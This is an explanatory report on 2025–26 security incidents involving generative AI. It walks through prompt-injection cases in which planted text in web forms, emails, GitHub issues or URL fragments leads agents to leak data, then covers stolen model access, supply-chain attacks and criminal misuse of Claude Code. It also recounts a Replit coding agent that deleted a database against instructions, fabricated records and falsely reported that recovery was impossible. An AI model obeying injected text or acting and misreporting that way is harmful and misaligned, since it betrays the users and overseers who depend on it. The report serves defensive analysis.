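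ForcedLeak affected Agentforce, a product from the business software company Salesforce for building agents that work with customer records. Noma Security showed that an attacker could enter instructions in the web form that many companies use to collect prospective customers' details. The text stayed in the company's sales records until the agent retrieved it. The agent could then follow the attacker's instructions instead of its own and send out customer data.

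Salesforce allowed the agent to send data only to approved web domains. But the registration of one approved domain had lapsed, and anyone could buy it for $5. As in EchoLeak, the attacker sent data out through an address that the system trusted. The flaw had a CVSS score of 9.4.

Browsers normally prevent a page on one website from reading what the user has open on another. A browser agent acting for the user can get around this protection because it can move between sites where the user is already logged in, so instructions on one site can lead to actions on another. The security firm Lasso Security demonstrated this in the summer of 2025 with Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. It used instructions in a GitHub issue to take over the browser's assistant, which could then extract messages from the user's Gmail account and help spread phishing messages.

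Brodt and colleagues point out that messages from a hijacked assistant come from the victim's real account and can copy the victim's writing style, so recipients have little reason to be suspicious. One successful injection can therefore lead to several further victims, even if nothing the model writes contains another injection.

An attacker can sometimes target an agent without controlling any page it visits. In November 2025, researchers at Cato Networks put instructions in the fragment of a web address, the part after the "#" sign, so a link to a legitimate website could carry an attack on the visitor's browser assistant. All of these cases were demonstrations, and they don't show whether criminals used the same methods.

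### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers can't reliably stop a model from following planted instructions, so several people have looked for combinations of abilities that an agent shouldn't have. The best known is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. A single injected instruction can be enough to steal data from an agent that has all three.

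Willison applied the idea to EchoLeak. Copilot could read the employee's mail and files, and an outsider could send it text by email. A developer who looked only at Copilot's list of tools might have missed the third ability, communicating with strangers, because Copilot couldn't send emails on its own. But it could write answers, and the software that displayed them could request an image from the internet.

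Removing any one of the three abilities would have stopped the attack, at some cost to Copilot's users:

| What the developer removes | Effect on EchoLeak | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to outsiders' content | Copilot never reads the attacker's email | Summaries and searches that cover mail from customers or suppliers |
| Access to private data | The instructions find nothing worth stealing | Answers about the company's own mail and files, which are much of Copilot's purpose |
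| A way to send information out | The secret stays inside the company | Links and images from outside sites in Copilot's answers |

The last of these, a ban on outside communication, looks like the easiest, and Microsoft had tried it. Its link filter and content security policy were meant to keep information from leaving. They failed because such a ban has to cover every route, and they missed a little-used image notation and a trusted service that forwards requests. ForcedLeak exploited a similar gap, one lapsed entry on an allowlist.

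Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft's later patches also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts. They acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore some relevant information. For example, an employee who asks for the latest on a contract might get an answer that leaves out the other company's last email.

Meta turned the same reasoning into a design rule called the Agents Rule of Two. An agent may have no more than two of three properties in a session unless a person supervises it. Help Net Security lists the same three properties as Willison, but SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, apparently a sponsored article, describes the third as changing things outside the agent.

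The difference affects how the rule applies to EchoLeak. If the third property includes communication with the outside, Copilot had all three properties and broke the rule. If it covers only changes to other systems, a developer could argue that Copilot just answered a question and so followed the rule, even though it leaked the company's secrets. The wider wording is therefore safer. A rule that also covers changes is better suited to the calendar attack, because an attacker can open a victim's windows without sending out any private data.

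Human approval wouldn't necessarily have stopped EchoLeak. The employee had asked for the answer and had no reason to object to it. An approval prompt would have helped only if it came before the software loaded the image, and many people would have approved the request because it pointed to a Microsoft address. Brodt and colleagues describe user confirmation as a defence that reduces the risk without removing it, because people make mistakes, and each confirmation slows the work down.

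The main drawback of limiting the three abilities is that agents need them to be useful. SC Media observes that people want an assistant to read their data, understand outside information and take action, and that trials have failed when developers restricted agents so much that they were of little use. A company can instead split the work between agents. One might read outside mail without access to private files, while another searches the files but never sees the mail. This helps only if the first agent can't pass an attacker's instructions to the second. Some of the most useful tasks, such as answering a customer from the company's own records, also need both kinds of material at once.

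An agent with only two of the properties can still be unsafe. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel says both rules help limit damage, but researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two present. The trifecta addresses data theft, and an attacker who wants to delete records or plant a backdoor may not need to read anything private first.

### Whether a better filter would solve the problem

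EchoLeak could reasonably be seen as the result of a series of mistakes. Microsoft's classifier was too easy to fool, its link filter missed part of a well-known notation, and its list of trusted addresses was too broad. Microsoft fixed the flaw in a few months. If every such attack depends on mistakes like these, better filters might eventually stop prompt injection without anyone having to give up useful features.

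Filters stop many attacks. In the email contest, most of the submissions that made the model call the tool correctly still failed to get past the defences. But an attacker can easily send more emails and needs only one to work. A company that receives thousands of messages a day would face considerable risk even if its filter missed very few attacks.

EchoLeak also shows why a classifier can't rely on wording alone. A request to collect a project's files is routine from a manager but dangerous from a stranger, even if the words are identical. To tell them apart, the system has to track who wrote each piece of text and what that person may request, which the model can't reliably do itself.

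Tests of defences against determined attackers support the sceptics. SC Media reports that human testers got past all 12 proposed defences in a study by Nasr and colleagues. It concludes that a fixed set of old attacks is a poor test, since real attackers study a defence and adapt to it. The study is strong evidence against a perfect filter but weaker evidence against filters as one defence among several, because an attack that takes an expert many attempts is still harder than one that works the first time.

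Brodt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a review of 21 types of defence. They say that input filters make attacks less likely, but that developers have to keep updating them as attackers find new methods. Filters leave the product's features intact. The measures that prevent an attack outright, such as keeping instructions and data apart or running the agent's actions in an isolated environment, all reduce what the product can do or how easy it is to use.

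One alternative is to put the decision outside the model, as in CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design in which the model proposes an action and a conventional program decides by fixed rules whether to allow it. An attacker might still mislead the model, but that wouldn't change the rules the program applies. SC Media reported that no mainstream software for running agents had yet adopted CaMeL or a related design, and that CaMeL had no version ready for commercial use.

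External controls also have to be protected from changes by the agent. OWASP's 2026 report includes a flaw in Cursor, a coding tool with a list of approved commands. Help Net Security explains that an attacker could alter the agent's working environment so that one of these harmless commands delivered malicious code. The list made the attack easier because Cursor ran approved commands without asking the user. The output of OpenAI's Codex CLI, another coding agent, could change the boundary of the isolated environment meant to contain the agent.

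OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get instructions past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. Supporters of the first view can therefore accept that filters will improve and still expect an agent with broad permissions to do more harm than a chatbot when a filter fails.

The low number of recorded incidents is harder to reconcile with this view. In its August 2026 list, OWASP ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, but acknowledged that it would have fallen outside the top ten if ranked by incident count alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP argued that fewer successful attacks reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop injection. That may be right, in which case current defences are stopping many attacks. But the count could also be low because few criminals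 have tried prompt injection yet.

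## The view that ordinary security failures did most of the damage

Prompt injection's low place in OWASP's incident data would make sense if attackers had easier methods. A thief with an employee's password can read the company's files directly and doesn't need to write an email that fools an AI assistant. People who blame ordinary security failures think generative AI gave criminals valuable new targets in 2025, and that criminals mostly reached them through stolen keys, weak passwords, open servers and tampered packages.

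The cloud security company Wiz took this position after finding an unprotected database at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Its researchers wrote that much of the attention goes to futuristic threats, while "the real dangers often come from basic risks". The security firm Trend Micro similarly wrote in its *State of AI Security Report 1H 2025* (2025) that the flaws hackers found in AI software at a 2025 contest had "nothing AI-specific in them, except the targets themselves".

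Trend Micro also says that criminals dislike risk, so they adopt new technology late and rarely change how they work without a large gain. It was explaining why few criminals had started using AI agents themselves, but the same caution would discourage them from trying an unreliable attack like prompt injection while stolen passwords still work.

Both companies sell protection against conventional attacks, so they benefit commercially from this argument, much as firms that sell defences against prompt injection benefit from warnings about it. Neither company adds up the losses from each kind of attack, so the claim that ordinary security failures did most of the damage has to rest on individual cases, some of which are much stronger evidence than others.

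### Stolen access to paid models

Companies usually pay for a cloud-hosted model according to how much text it processes, so anyone with a company's access key can run the model at its expense. Researchers at Sysdig, another cloud security company, named this practice "LLMjacking" in May 2024. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, describes an attack that went roughly as follows:

1. The attackers broke into a system that ran an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and copied the cloud credentials they found. The flaw they used has a CVE number from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.
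2. They had a script that could test credentials on ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.
3. On Amazon's cloud, they asked a model for an answer of an impossible length. Amazon's service rejected the request, but the type of error showed whether the account could use the model. Since the model never produced an answer, the test added nothing noticeable to the victim's bill.
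4. They checked whether the account kept a record of prompts and answers, which could have exposed what they did next.
5. They probably then added the credentials to a reverse proxy, a server that accepts customers' requests and forwards them to a model using one of the stolen keys. The customers never see the keys, so the seller can keep charging for access.

Brucato inferred the resale from traces of an open-source proxy program and did not observe a sale. He also calculated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. This assumes that the attackers run Claude 2, an Anthropic model, nonstop at the maximum rate of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four Amazon regions, at an average price of 1.6 cents per thousand tokens. The figure is an upper limit for that model, and Brucato doesn't report that anyone received such a bill.

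Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) raised the estimated maximum that an attack could cost a victim to more than $100,000 a day for the newer Claude 3 Opus. By then attackers were also trying to enable models that the account's owner had not. Some turned off prompt logging, whereas earlier attackers had avoided accounts that used it.

Most of the tenfold increase in requests that Sysdig reported for July 2024 came in two bursts, which a small number of people could have caused. Of the roughly 85,000 requests Sysdig detected over several months, 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July. The bursts still show how quickly a thief can run up costs.

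People often used the stolen access for simple purposes. Some attackers hadn't checked whether their prompts were being recorded, so Sysdig could read them. About 95% of these prompts involved role play, much of it sexual. One user was apparently a student in Russia who wanted help with a university project on building a chatbot. Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services there. A long role-playing session costs the account's owner as much as any other use of the same length.

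Microsoft's legal action against a network it calls Storm-2139 shows the resale business in more detail. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft filed its first complaint on 19 December 2024 against ten people whose names it didn't yet know. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of them, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

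Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators, providers and users. The creators wrote tools for getting into AI services and bypassing their safeguards. The providers adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often with several levels of service and price. The users made images that Microsoft's rules prohibit, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

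The stolen keys were strings of 52 random letters and numbers, and a program that sends one with its request gets the customer's access. Programmers sometimes leave keys in public code by accident, and thieves use software to search for them. Microsoft's public statement says the network collected exposed credentials from public sources, but Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the same day, says the company doesn't know exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys. The complaint also names the open-source proxy program that Brucato had found traces of.

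Microsoft alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images. Court orders allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network used, but such orders come early in a case and don't establish that the allegations are true. After the seizure, suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers and blamed one another. One message described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and suggested that the thefts from Microsoft's cloud could run into millions. The message was anonymous and its writer was trying to get someone else into trouble, so it is a poor source for either number.

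The defendants allegedly combined several classes of attack by stealing access, evading the safeguards and then misusing the model. But three of the users in the complaint apparently gained access without making anything that Microsoft prohibits, so their only offence was the theft.

Criminals were already stealing and probably reselling model access before 2025, and Microsoft's lawsuit over Storm-2139 mainly made that trade visible. The filings became public in January 2025, but Microsoft had discovered the stolen keys in late July 2024, the same month as the bursts that Sysdig recorded.

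By the end of 2025, some sellers of AI access were looking for models they could use without a key. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes attacks on honeypots, decoy servers that the security firm Pillar Security set up to attract attackers and record what they did. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. Bots searched the internet for AI servers without passwords. Computers linked to an online marketplace then tested the servers, typically two to eight hours after a scan, to see which models they ran and how well the models answered. The marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

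Cohen and Fogel call this the first publicly documented campaign of its kind with a full commercial operation behind it. Microsoft had already described providers selling access in tiers, so the commercial side was less new than this suggests. The systematic search for open servers is the clearer change from 2024. The 35,000 decoy sessions show that attackers were interested, but they don't measure victims' losses, because an attack on a decoy costs no real company anything.

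### Open databases and a default password

Attackers also want the information that AI companies hold. In early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model was attracting worldwide attention, Wiz's researchers checked the company's security from outside. They found about 30 DeepSeek addresses that anyone could reach. Most looked harmless, but two had unusual open ports (numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections). Within minutes of starting, the researchers found that both led to a database with no password.

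The database contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Anyone who found it could take full control of it by typing commands into a web browser. Wiz says that its researchers listed the contents but ran no more intrusive queries, and that DeepSeek promptly closed off access after Wiz reported the problem.

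Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database that let people read what users had typed without jailbreaking the model. The exposure was serious, but Wiz does not report that anyone else copied the data, so no theft is confirmed. Other people could have found the database as easily as Wiz did, and an outsider can't tell whether they had.

An even simpler mistake affected people applying for jobs at McDonald's. About 90% of the chain's franchisees use McHire, a recruitment site where applicants chat with a bot called Olivia. The bot, made by Paradox.ai, collects their contact details and shift preferences and gives them a personality test. In mid-2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined the site after seeing complaints on Reddit that Olivia gave nonsensical answers.

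*Would you like an IDOR with that?* describes two serious problems found in a few hours. The login page for restaurant owners accepted "123456" as both the username and the password. From that account, a second flaw gave access to any applicant's chats and contact details. This flaw, called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), occurs when a system returns whichever record a user requests without checking whether that user has a right to see it.

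The two flaws made 64 million records accessible. Paradox said the researchers had viewed and downloaded only five chats containing applicants' information, and that nobody else had got into the test account, which was last used in 2019. If Paradox's records are right, the password put millions of people at risk but did not lead to harm. McDonald's said the problem was fixed on the day it told Paradox to act, according to Communications of the ACM.

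Krebs on Security (2025), a news site that investigates cybercrime, found that criminals had separately stolen passwords from Paradox. In June 2025, malware on the device of a Paradox developer in Vietnam copied hundreds of his passwords, most of them weak and many nearly identical. He had once used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox accounts of several large companies, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin.

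Paradox replied that few of the passwords still worked and that it had required an additional login check since 2020. But the malware had also taken the developer's login for the system that enforces this check, along with a cookie (a file that keeps a user logged in) marked as valid until December. Someone also appears to have offered to sell remote access to the developer's device. Similar malware had infected another employee's computer at the end of 2024, and browser records showed that both employees had repeatedly downloaded pirated films and television programmes, a common source of infection. Krebs on Security does not report that the thieves reached any applicants' data.

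Paradox had passed two demanding security audits in 2019. It told Krebs on Security that it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards at the time. Its annual security tests had also missed the account with the password "123456".

Both cases count here because this report defines a deployed generative AI system to include the data and accounts around the model. A sceptic might object that they have little to do with AI, since a recruitment site with an ordinary web form could have failed in the same way. But an applicant whose personality test leaks is no better off because the model worked properly. The definition does favour the view that ordinary failures did most of the damage, since a count limited to attacks that exploit how models behave would exclude both cases.

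### Flaws in the software that runs models

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines needs a program to load the model and answer requests. It may also have a vector database, which stores text so that an application can find passages relevant to a question. Attackers can target this software without sending the model a prompt.

In May 2025, the hacking competition Pwn2Own included a category for AI software for the first time. Contestants attack products with flaws they have found, and the organisers pass the details to the makers. They revealed 28 previously unknown flaws in all, seven of them in the AI category. According to Trend Micro, which runs the competition, the causes were familiar:

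- Someone had left material from the development stage in Chroma, a vector database that many AI applications use to retrieve text, and a contestant exploited it.
- Redis, a widely used data store that can also serve as a vector database, contained an outdated version of another program.
- Several teams attacked NVIDIA's Triton server, which runs models, with flaws that NVIDIA already knew about and was fixing. One team won by combining four flaws.

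These were demonstrations, like most of the attacks on assistants, and the category was new, so there are no earlier results to compare them with. Trend Micro's surveys of servers that anyone on the internet can reach are more useful for comparing years. In November 2024 it found more than 3,000 servers running Ollama, a popular program for running models, without a password. By the time of its 2025 report there were more than 10,000. It also found around 240 exposed Chroma servers in 2024. In May 2025 it found over 200 with no protection and another 300 that were reachable but protected.

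Part of this growth must come from more people using the programs. Without knowing how many people ran Ollama each year, we can't tell whether its users became more careless. For someone looking for free access to a model, the number of open servers matters more than the proportion of servers left open, and that number more than tripled in well under a year. The scanning that Cohen and Fogel recorded targeted this kind of server.

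Nobody attacked Ollama at Pwn2Own, although some contestants told Trend Micro they knew how. Its developers release updates so often that one might have removed a flaw before the contest. Criminals have no such deadline and can look for servers whose owners haven't installed the update, and they may not need a flaw if a server has no password.

Trend Micro's remark that there was nothing AI-specific about the flaws applies only to those in the contest. The same report cites EchoLeak as a sign that flaws specific to AI agents had begun to appear. It also describes experiments in which the company's researchers used hidden instructions to make a test agent leak files and stored chats. Trend Micro therefore supports the case for ordinary failures but does not reject the one for hijacked agents.

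### Tampered packages and model files

Developers build AI applications largely from other people's software, and a change to one popular package can reach thousands of companies. Model files carry a similar risk, because loading one can run code hidden inside it, a problem known as unsafe deserialisation.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, examined which security problems developers discuss. They took the models listed in January 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and collected public discussions from there and from linked GitHub projects. A language model they had trained to recognise security topics picked out 312,868 posts, and they read a sample of 753. Unsafe deserialisation and incompatible software components were among the most frequent problems.

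The researchers count accidents as well as attacks, so their results reflect what worries developers more than what criminals do. A search for obvious security terms such as "vulnerability" found about 1% of the posts they first collected, while the trained model classed 14% as related to security.

Their main example of a real attack is the compromise of Ultralytics, a package for analysing images, in December 2024. The attackers exploited a template injection flaw, in which software treats text from an outsider as part of its own commands. This let them publish malicious versions on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. These versions mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Developers noticed the problem with the published package and worked it out together on GitHub. Ultralytics' own models don't generate anything, but users of ComfyUI, a program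 for running image generators, also found the mining software.

In 2025 attackers began tampering with the tools that agents use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers a tool through that standard. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp as the first malicious MCP server that researchers caught in the wild. Its publisher released fifteen harmless versions, then added one line of code that sent data out.

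*Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, a Help Net Security article on a report by the technology company Cisco, describes what appears to be the same package. The package posed as an email tool and copied users' outgoing messages to the attacker.

EchoLeak also stole private information through an assistant, but it depended on the model following instructions in a stranger's email. The postmark-mcp attack worked even if the model followed only its user's instructions. If a user asked the model to email a customer, it called the tool, which sent the email and copied the attacker. Reviewing the package before installation might not have helped either, since the first fifteen versions contained no malicious code.

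Also in 2025, researchers disclosed CVE-2025-6514, a flaw that could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Hundreds of thousands of developers used the affected MCP software, and the flaw scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity, slightly higher than EchoLeak. A severity score measures what an attacker could do with a flaw. The postmark-mcp case has no score, but it is better evidence of crime in 2025 because the publisher released a malicious product.

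The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 resembled the one on Ultralytics but had a wider reach. LiteLLM passes requests from an application to different companies' models, and dozens of agent frameworks depend on it. According to Help Net Security, the attackers obtained the token that LiteLLM's developers used to publish on PyPI through a compromised automated build process for Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. They then published two versions of LiteLLM with a backdoor.

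A malicious version of LiteLLM was available for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so this figure is not a count of victims. Many people could have received the malicious version without choosing to install LiteLLM, by updating a framework that used it.

Help Net Security attributes the attack to hackerbot-claw, an autonomous bot that supposedly needed no human direction after its launch. That would be a remarkable change in how attackers work, but a brief news account is weak evidence for it. Whether or not a bot acted alone, the attack succeeded because of a stolen publishing token, and developers had to protect such tokens long before they had language models.

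The methods in these cases changed less than the value of what a malicious package could reach. Cryptocurrency miners steal electricity and computing time, but a tampered email tool has access to private correspondence, and a program like LiteLLM often handles both a company's prompts and the keys to its model accounts.

### Whether agents make the old failures worse

People who emphasise agents can accept most of this and still think it misses the main change. An ordinary failure does more damage when it involves a system with access to many others. Someone who gets past a weak password on a chatbot that only answers questions can run up a bill and perhaps read conversations. If the same password protects an agent's tools, the intruder may be able to read source code, copy a customer database or run commands on the company's machines.

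Cohen and Fogel make this argument about MCP servers. Fogel also co-led OWASP's report on agent security, so he has helped document both hijacked agents and ordinary break-ins. By late January 2026, 60% of the attack traffic on their decoys came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers. They believe this group wanted a way into companies' internal networks, unlike the marketplace, which wanted models to resell. This is an inference, because the decoys recorded only the search.

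Figures in the Cisco report support Fogel's complaint about the pace of deployment. Most organisations planned to use agents, but only 29% said they were ready to secure them. Cisco lists excessive access among the problems researchers found in tools built on MCP.

An accident in 2025 showed how much damage an agent can do with its permissions. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a working database after its user told it to change nothing. It then invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored. There was no attacker, so this report doesn't count it as an attack. But OWASP points out that an attacker who took control of such an assistant would have had the same permissions, whether they got in with a stolen password or an injected instruction.

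Defenders of the ordinary-failures view can reasonably reply that companies made an ordinary security mistake when they gave agents more access than the work required. Security engineers have long advised companies to grant each user and program only the access needed to do the job. Brucato gave the same advice about stolen model access in 2024, and also recommended fixing known flaws and not storing keys in readable form.

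The two sides differ more over remedies. A company can put a password on an open server, cancel a stolen key or remove a malicious package, and these fixes work regardless of how the model behaves. The only dependable protection against prompt injection is to limit what the agent can do, which also makes it less useful. Ordinary failures may therefore cause more harm in a given year and still be easier to fix.

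Some attacks depend on both prompt injection and lax access controls. In one case that Cisco describes, an attacker hid instructions in a GitHub issue. An agent connected to GitHub through MCP read the issue, followed the instructions and leaked data from private projects. A more careful administrator could have kept the agent from accessing private projects while it read public messages. Ignoring the instructions would also have prevented the leak, but the company could fully control only the agent's access.

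## The view that misuse of the models outweighed attacks on them

A criminal who wants help from a model can often get it by opening an account and asking, without hijacking someone's assistant or breaking into a server. People who regard misuse as the larger problem think most of the harm in 2025 happened this way, through models that were working properly. A list of hijacked agents, open servers and tampered packages would miss these cases.

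Marchal and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten of the cases they drew from press coverage in 2023 and early 2024 involved no attack on a model. For 2025 the main evidence comes from AI developers, who can examine how people use their accounts. OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and by October 2025 had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Anthropic and Google publish similar reports.

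### From advice to action

In 2024 the developers mainly described people who used chatbots for help with writing, translation and research, and such uses continued in 2025. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI described accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and scripting and whose work seemed to match the needs of Chinese intelligence. OpenAI (2025) also banned accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminals who wanted help with malware, including programs that steal passwords. Overall, it judged that October that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain new offensive abilities from its models.

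Anthropic had taken a more alarming view in August. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), it argued that models had started to carry out attacks as well as advise on them, and that people with few technical skills could do work that used to require years of training. One example is a UK seller who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently couldn't have written the encryption without Claude.

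The two companies disagree less than it seems. Ransomware is an old kind of attack, but someone who can now write it with a model's help has gained a new ability, and a skilled hacker who works faster can reach more victims.

The change also didn't begin exactly at the start of 2025. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a Chinese hacker who used Claude as an adviser and programmer during a nine-month campaign against Vietnam and appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers and government databases. The campaign must have begun in 2024.

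North Korea's remote workers are the clearest example of misuse that a count of compromised systems would miss. For years, North Koreans have taken remote technical jobs under false identities to earn money for the government. Anthropic found that some of them now relied on Claude to invent a career history, prepare for interviews and then do the job. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. They seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without help, yet their employers were apparently satisfied. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a similar scheme in June, so the evidence doesn't come from Anthropic alone.

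According to FBI assessments that Anthropic cites, these schemes bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But they existed before generative AI, so the total doesn't measure how much harm the models added. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls this added harm "uplift" and tries to judge it by speed, scale and depth. The view that misuse outweighed attacks on the models is much easier to support if misuse includes every crime in which someone used a chatbot than if it includes only the harm that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

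In October 2024, for example, Anthropic banned two accounts belonging to a North Korean group that tricks programmers with fake job offers. The group abandoned two other accounts without sending Claude any requests. It still went on to compromise more than 140 victims, according to outside researchers.

### The August 2025 extortion case

The main case in Anthropic's August report is a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic says the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. It went roughly as follows:

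1. The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. The file listed preferred methods and falsely claimed that the work was authorised security testing.
2. Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the systems through which staff connect to an organisation's network from elsewhere, and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and type.
3. It helped the criminal move through the networks, find important servers and collect passwords. It also disguised hacking tools so that Microsoft's antivirus software wouldn't recognise them.
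4. It extracted and organised the stolen records, which included patients' details, bank accounts and documents subject to arms export controls.
5. It studied the victims' finances to choose a ransom and wrote a note for each one, with threats suited to the laws that applied to that victim. The notes appeared when an infected machine started up.

Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, with a deadline of two or three days. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone paid. "Potentially affected" is also weaker than a count of confirmed thefts, although Anthropic describes data stolen from several victims, including a defence contractor. Anthropic published simulated ransom notes rather than the originals, so outsiders can't easily match the campaign to known extortion cases.

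Extortionists did all of this before they had language models. Anthropic considers it new that one person could do the work of a team, with the model making some of the decisions, such as which files to take.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, says the group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims.

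The group had built a framework around Claude Code that divided an attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The instances used MCP to run common security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The operators also claimed to work for a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences.

| Stage | What the operators did | What Claude did |
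|---|---|---|
| Start | Chose the targets and gave Claude the cover story | Very little |
| Reconnaissance | Gave general direction | Mapped the targets' systems and looked for weak points |
| Break-in | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack | Found flaws, then wrote and tested code to exploit them |
| Spread | Approved the use of stolen passwords and access to the most sensitive systems | Collected passwords and tried them on other systems |
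| Theft | Approved what to take | Searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to intelligence |
| Handover | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams | Kept detailed records of the attack |

In one example, Claude found a flaw that let an outsider make a company's server send requests on the outsider's behalf. Claude wrote code to exploit the flaw and, after a person approved, used it to get in and explore the internal network. Claude's work took between one and four hours, and the person's took between two and ten minutes.

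Anthropic estimates from the speed, number and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude, so it would have trouble counting the hours people spent elsewhere, for example on building the framework. In a shorter account published the same day, Anthropic says that people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

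The people also made the most important decisions, so "autonomous" needs some qualification. The House Committee on Homeland Security used the more cautious description "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to spend time checking its results, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

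At a congressional hearing in December, Anthropic's Logan Graham said the hackers hadn't broken into the company or compromised the model's internal code, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. They had deceived the model into helping them, which is a form of jailbreak, but the case is mainly one of misuse because the victims were the organisations they spied on.

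### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Threat reports normally include indicators of compromise, traces of an attack that other organisations can look for on their own networks, such as web addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without them, defenders couldn't tell whether they had been victims too.

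A security specialist known as djnn complained that almost nothing in Anthropic's account could be verified, including which tools the hackers used and what they stole. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes this and several other hostile reactions. BleepingComputer says in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that its requests for technical information went unanswered.

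Other critics questioned how much the model could have done. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why it would do what these hackers wanted 90% of the time when everyone else had to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. His comments appear in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), which also questions the value of the automation when so few of the attacks succeeded. The researcher Kevin Beaumont said the hackers weren't inventing anything new.

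Some critics suspected Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun wasn't a neutral judge, since Meta released open models itself. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* considers a simpler commercial motive, that a company can gain customers' trust by disclosing bad news about itself.

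The lack of indicators is the most serious of these objections, because without them readers have only Anthropic's word for almost everything. But it isn't evidence that the campaign didn't happen, and Anthropic says it gave information privately to the authorities and affected organisations. Beaumont's point is compatible with Anthropic's account, which says the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and put their own work into connecting them. The low success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often similar groups succeed when people do all the work.

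Anthropic made one correction, the day after publication. Its shorter account had claimed that Claude made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic changed to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error was large, and it affected the speed Anthropic had offered as proof that a model was doing the work. The corrected rate would still be too fast for a person typing.

Anthropic's 2026 report provides indicators for several new cases, although it doesn't present them as an answer to the critics. It says that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated. One of these attackers, a Russian espionage group, redirected hotel guests' Wi-Fi traffic and tried to infect their devices. Microsoft had published its own account of that method in July 2026. The general doubt that criminals and spies could get models to link the steps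 of an attack therefore looks weaker than in 2025, but none of this confirms the details of GTG-1002.

A less dramatic case from 2025 has better support. In October the security firm Volexity described a group it calls UTA0388, thought to have links to China, and published indicators that others could check. According to The Stack, Volexity was highly confident that the group used language models, citing the speed, number and variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. OpenAI searched its own account records and found ChatGPT users whose activity overlapped with public reports on this group and another. At least one had registered with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages. The two organisations reached a similar conclusion from different evidence, but the help they described was with phishing and scripts, which is much closer to what developers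 were describing in 2024.

### Copying a model through its own interface

Some customers want to copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. According to Anthropic's 2026 report, OpenAI has drawn attention to unauthorised distillation since early 2025, and Google published a report on it in 2026. Anthropic's detailed accusations concern 2026, so they are better evidence of how the copying works than of how much took place in 2025.

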